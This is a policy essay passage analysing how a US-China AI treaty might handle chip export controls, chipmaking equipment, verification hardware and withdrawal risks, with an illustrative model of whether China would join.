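A treaty that China had helped to write, and could have refused to sign, would be hard to call containment. Scher and colleagues sketch how the United States and China might reach one. Their leaders would first make a joint declaration. In the second stage, the two governments would set up secure channels, exchange confidential information about data centres and warn each other before large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate binding limits while testing methods for checking how chips are used. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage.

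The two sides share some language that a treaty could use. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan calls for tiered safety governance and the free flow of non-sensitive technical resources. The word "non-sensitive" leaves room for an agreed list of sensitive goods, though the governments might well disagree about whether chips belong on it.

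If China helped write the treaty, it could bargain for weak inspections. Belfield notes that Soviet objections to on-site inspections hindered arms control during the Cold War. China's role could also be nominal if Washington and its allies finished a draft before inviting its comments.

If a joint body decided who has complied, no single government would control that decision, but the voting rule matters a great deal. Under MIRI's draft, China could veto new restrictions on itself. It could not protect its supply, because an American veto would stop a shipment just as an American export control would.

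Members could reverse the default, so that shipments to a certified country went ahead unless the body voted to stop them. The World Trade Organization similarly adopts its judges' rulings unless every member, including the winner, objects. But a government that dislikes a joint body's decisions can often find another way to stop them. Washington, which could not veto the WTO's rulings, blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, and since December 2019 the appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases.

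Secrecy also complicates testing. Scholefield and colleagues explain that a national AI safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. China and the United States would then each have to trust the other's institute to report accurately on that country's models.

### What a country gets, and when

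Financial help has the best record, because of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund. An AI treaty could pay for regulators and inspections, or share computing power and research. In MIRI's draft, Executive Council members would fund the regular budget, so most countries would owe nothing toward it.

Sharing benefits would do little for China, which would be one of the donors. It can also look like a way to win customers. Scholefield and colleagues cite a suggestion that shared benefits may appeal to leading AI states that want a larger share of the world market, and a country that already worries about dependence might notice that motive.

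For China, the important question is whether the chips would arrive. A guarantee of access could require members to license sales to a certified country within a fixed time, and let them refuse only after the joint body had found a breach. That would raise *q*, the probability that supply resumes after China complies. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve in Kazakhstan of uranium for reactor fuel, for countries that lose their usual supply for political reasons. A reserve of chips would be less useful because, as Belfield notes, chips become outdated within years or even months.

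A stronger guarantee would release a country from its own limits if members cut off its supplies without finding that it had broken the agreement. China would then have a remedy that did not depend on Congress. But a trade dispute could end the limits on AI, and release from them might not repair the damage from losing supplies. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it. Iran later exceeded the limits, but that did not restore the relief.

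Delaying the trade ban for a year or two after signing would give outsiders time to join and show that members preferred to have them inside. The ozone and chemical weapons treaties phased in their trade bans, and Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments support waiting to impose a ban until enough countries have agreed.

The obvious drawback of a delay is hoarding. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that once every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors need to search only for chips that already exist, and a delay would increase the number of those chips. The delay would also mean little to China unless Washington suspended its own controls in the meantime.

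The restrictions would be easier to lift for a country that complied if they were legally separate from other export controls. Members would restrict AI chips for safety reasons only through the treaty, using separate laws and control lists, and keep their national controls for other purposes, such as weapons parts. China could then see which restrictions would end if it complied. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent, because Western suppliers kept separate controls that could still apply to the convention's members.

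Treaty measures and national controls would cover the same chips, and the same officials would probably run both. Some safety researchers see national controls as an aid to a treaty, or even an alternative to one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that international cooperation may not be necessary if strong chip controls and cybersecurity preserve the American lead. They add that export controls can make an agreement easier to verify by reducing the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

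*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), a scholarly paper, routinely uses "containment" for the American restrictions on chips, equipment and technical support. Moving those restrictions into a new law would not change how Beijing sees them if the same buyers still could not get chips. Washington would also have to give up a bargaining tool it has traded for magnets and revenue.

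### Chips without the machines to make them

Under MIRI's draft, members can normally expect approval to buy AI chips, but they need the consensus of the Executive Council to buy chipmaking equipment. The Council would assess the risk that the buyer will divert the machines or withdraw from the treaty.

Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up its own chip supply chain and then leaves. Notes to a parallel draft on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies raise the same concern. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making them for many. If a country buys 100,000 chips and leaves, five years later it has 100,000 ageing chips. If it instead leaves with the machines for a factory that makes 100,000 chips a year, it will have made 500,000 by then, and the remaining members could no longer slow it down by stopping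 sales.

This caution is reasonable. Inspectors could probably monitor a chip factory well enough while its owner remained a member. Koopmanschap and Barten think factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex for anyone to build one secretly today. But inspectors can't stop a government from openly quitting the agreement, or easily make a nuclear power surrender its equipment when it leaves. North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, announced in 2003 that it was leaving and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

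The rule makes members comfortable selling chips because they could stop later, but that would also make China doubt the promise of access. Chips soon go out of date, so a country without its own advanced factories has to keep buying them. Belfield regards this as an advantage, since withholding new chips would keep a country from competing at the frontier. To Beijing, it would look like permanent dependence on suppliers that have already cut China off once.

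The voting rule makes this worse, because Washington could use its veto to refuse every machine for as long as the treaty lasted. Washington would be judging the risk that China might one day withdraw, and complying now couldn't prove that China would stay. A treaty could therefore use a conduct test for chips and still depend on a political judgement.

China would have a veto too. The draft covers equipment transfers within member countries as well as between them, so China could block the shipment of a Dutch machine to an American factory and use that power to bargain. But if each side blocked the other, everyone would keep the factories they already had, and the best ones are in Taiwan and other places friendly to the United States.

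China could not easily get around the restrictions by inventing its own chipmaking machines, either, because MIRI's draft also restricts research on better AI chips and on better ways to make them. The research limits are meant to stop small or hidden groups of chips from becoming dangerous, and they would apply to TSMC as much as to Chinese firms. But they would still hold China's chipmaking near its present level. A Chinese official looking for signs of containment would find them more easily in these clauses than in the ban on selling to outsiders.

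Nuclear trade has a similar divide. Exporters sell reactor fuel much more readily than enrichment technology, because the technology can also produce material for bombs. Iran argued for years that NPT membership gave it a right to enrich uranium, and much of the dispute over its programme was about that claim. The precedent suggests that members can maintain such a divide, but that a country with industrial ambitions may never accept it as fair.

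### Partial answers to the equipment problem

Members could release equipment in stages. A country might get chips when inspectors certify it, spare parts and servicing after two years of compliance, older machines after five and the most advanced ones last. Each stage would give it more to lose by leaving. The schedule would have to run automatically unless the joint body found a breach, because China would put little trust in a promise that Washington could reconsider at every step.

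Staging may be safer than the two-factory example suggests. Chipmaking machines need maintenance, which is why the American bill aimed at ASML would stop servicing in China as well as sales. A country that left the agreement with a full set of foreign machines might struggle to keep them running. But this protection would weaken as its own engineers learned to make parts, and a patient government could wait until the last stage to leave.

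Scher and colleagues mention several ways to make withdrawal harder, though they leave them out of their draft:

- American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large clusters that would permanently shut them off.
- New AI chips could stop working unless several members kept renewing their licenses.
- Countries could put important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner withdrew.

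These switches would reassure the members more than the buyer. A Chinese official who fears that Washington will stop selling chips would hardly welcome an American switch that could turn off the chips China already has, even though China would hold a matching one. A jointly owned factory in a third country might be easier to accept, but ownership doesn't guarantee supply. Iran bought a stake in a uranium enrichment plant in France in the 1970s, and after its 1979 revolution it never received enriched uranium from the plant.

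Verifying where chips are located addresses a different risk, that a buyer moves them to an undeclared site. Scher and Thiergart describe two approaches. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres to count chips and set up cameras, but they would need physical access. Alternatively, a chip could exchange signed messages with servers in known places around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server. The chip would reveal only its general location, and nobody would have to enter the building.

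The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Anyone who extracted the key could make other hardware answer in the chip's place. The buyer also has to trust that the device has no hidden way to spy on or disable the chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a special processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor could check a chip's approximate location and limit how people use the chip. For all sides to trust the design, it would have to be fully open source, auditable and able to withstand attacks by governments. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and add it to existing chips.

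*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that a government can use such hardware-enabled devices to enforce its own export controls even if nobody else trusts the devices. A treaty couldn't rely on devices that only Washington trusted, so China should probably help design them and inspect samples before any are sold.

Location checks would make it safer to sell China more chips, but not chipmaking equipment. Members would already know where a large chip factory was, but they would still have to worry about what it would produce if its owner left the treaty.

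### The same ban under two designs

Suppose a treaty bars members from selling advanced AI chips to some countries. In one version, the US Commerce Department decides which countries. In the other, the ban covers any country that fails a published test, and a joint body that includes China runs the test. A country that passes is guaranteed a supply of chips.

The Washington list would name China and give it no way to get its name removed. Suppose a coalition seeking containment would choose this design with probability 0.9, and one seeking safety with probability 0.3. If China initially put *p*, the probability that the coalition seeks containment, at 0.6, seeing the list would lead it to raise *p* to about 0.82. China would also doubt that compliance would restore its supply, since an American official could keep it on the list for any reason.

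A coalition that wanted to deny China chips would be unlikely to offer the conduct test. If the probability of offering it were 0.2 under containment and 0.6 under a safety motive, China's *p* would fall to about 0.33. The guarantee would raise *q*. China's leaders could also present the decision as joining a body they helped run, which would lower *S*, the political cost of yielding to a rival.

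The table applies the earlier illustrative model to a country that has already lost most of its access to chips. *S* is 4 under the Washington list and 2 under the joint body. *A*, the value of the access gained by joining, falls from 5 to 3 in the last row because members withhold chipmaking equipment.

| Design | China's *p* | Highest *p* at which it would join |
|---|---|---|
| Washington list (*q* = 0.25) | 0.82 | 0.04 |
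| Conduct test and joint body (*q* = 0.75) | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| The same, without equipment (*q* = 0.75) | 0.33 | 0.24 |

With these invented numbers, China refuses the first design and joins under the second. It refuses the third, in which members withhold the equipment, even though the equipment clause has not made it more suspicious.

A middle power such as Malaysia would worry more about its own position than about American motives towards China. Washington has often changed its chip rules since January 2025 without setting any safety test that Malaysia could have passed, so under the list Malaysia would probably conclude that lobbying Washington mattered more than safety rules. If China stayed on the list, Malaysia might also have to give up Chinese partners to keep its chips. That kind of sacrifice made the non-aligned country in the earlier example much less willing to join.

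Under the conduct test, Malaysia would know what it had to do. Hardware checks could help it prove that chips in its data centres had not gone to unauthorised users. It would still face the cost of inspections, and it might resent a body in which only the United States and China had vetoes. Seats for other countries would address part of that complaint, as would regional institutes to help with testing, which Scholefield and colleagues suggest.

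A sceptical American senator would probably like the list because it would leave the decision to the US government and deny chips to China without China's consent. But the list would not get inspectors into Chinese data centres, and the senator might also ask why American companies should accept limits under a treaty when the government can already ban those sales on its own.

The conduct test would put inspectors in China, which is the best argument for it in the Senate. The senator would weigh that against having Chinese inspectors in American data centres and giving China a vote on American exports. China could also cheat and still pass the test. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. MIRI's draft would require countries to declare clusters of more than 16 H100s.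 The senator would have to trust informants, sales records and surprise inspections to find many of the smaller clusters.

The senator would therefore see a generous offer to China as a danger to the United States. The senator would probably vote for the treaty only if it included at least the equipment restriction, which is the one that kept China out in the example.

Senators could also insist on keeping national export controls intact, as the United States did when it ratified the chemical weapons treaty. That condition might win the last few votes needed for ratification, but China would know that Washington could still refuse to sell it chips after it complied. If that lowered *q* from 0.75 to 0.5, China's threshold under the conduct test would fall from 0.41 to 0.27. That is below the *p* of 0.33, so China would stay out even if members were willing to sell it the equipment.
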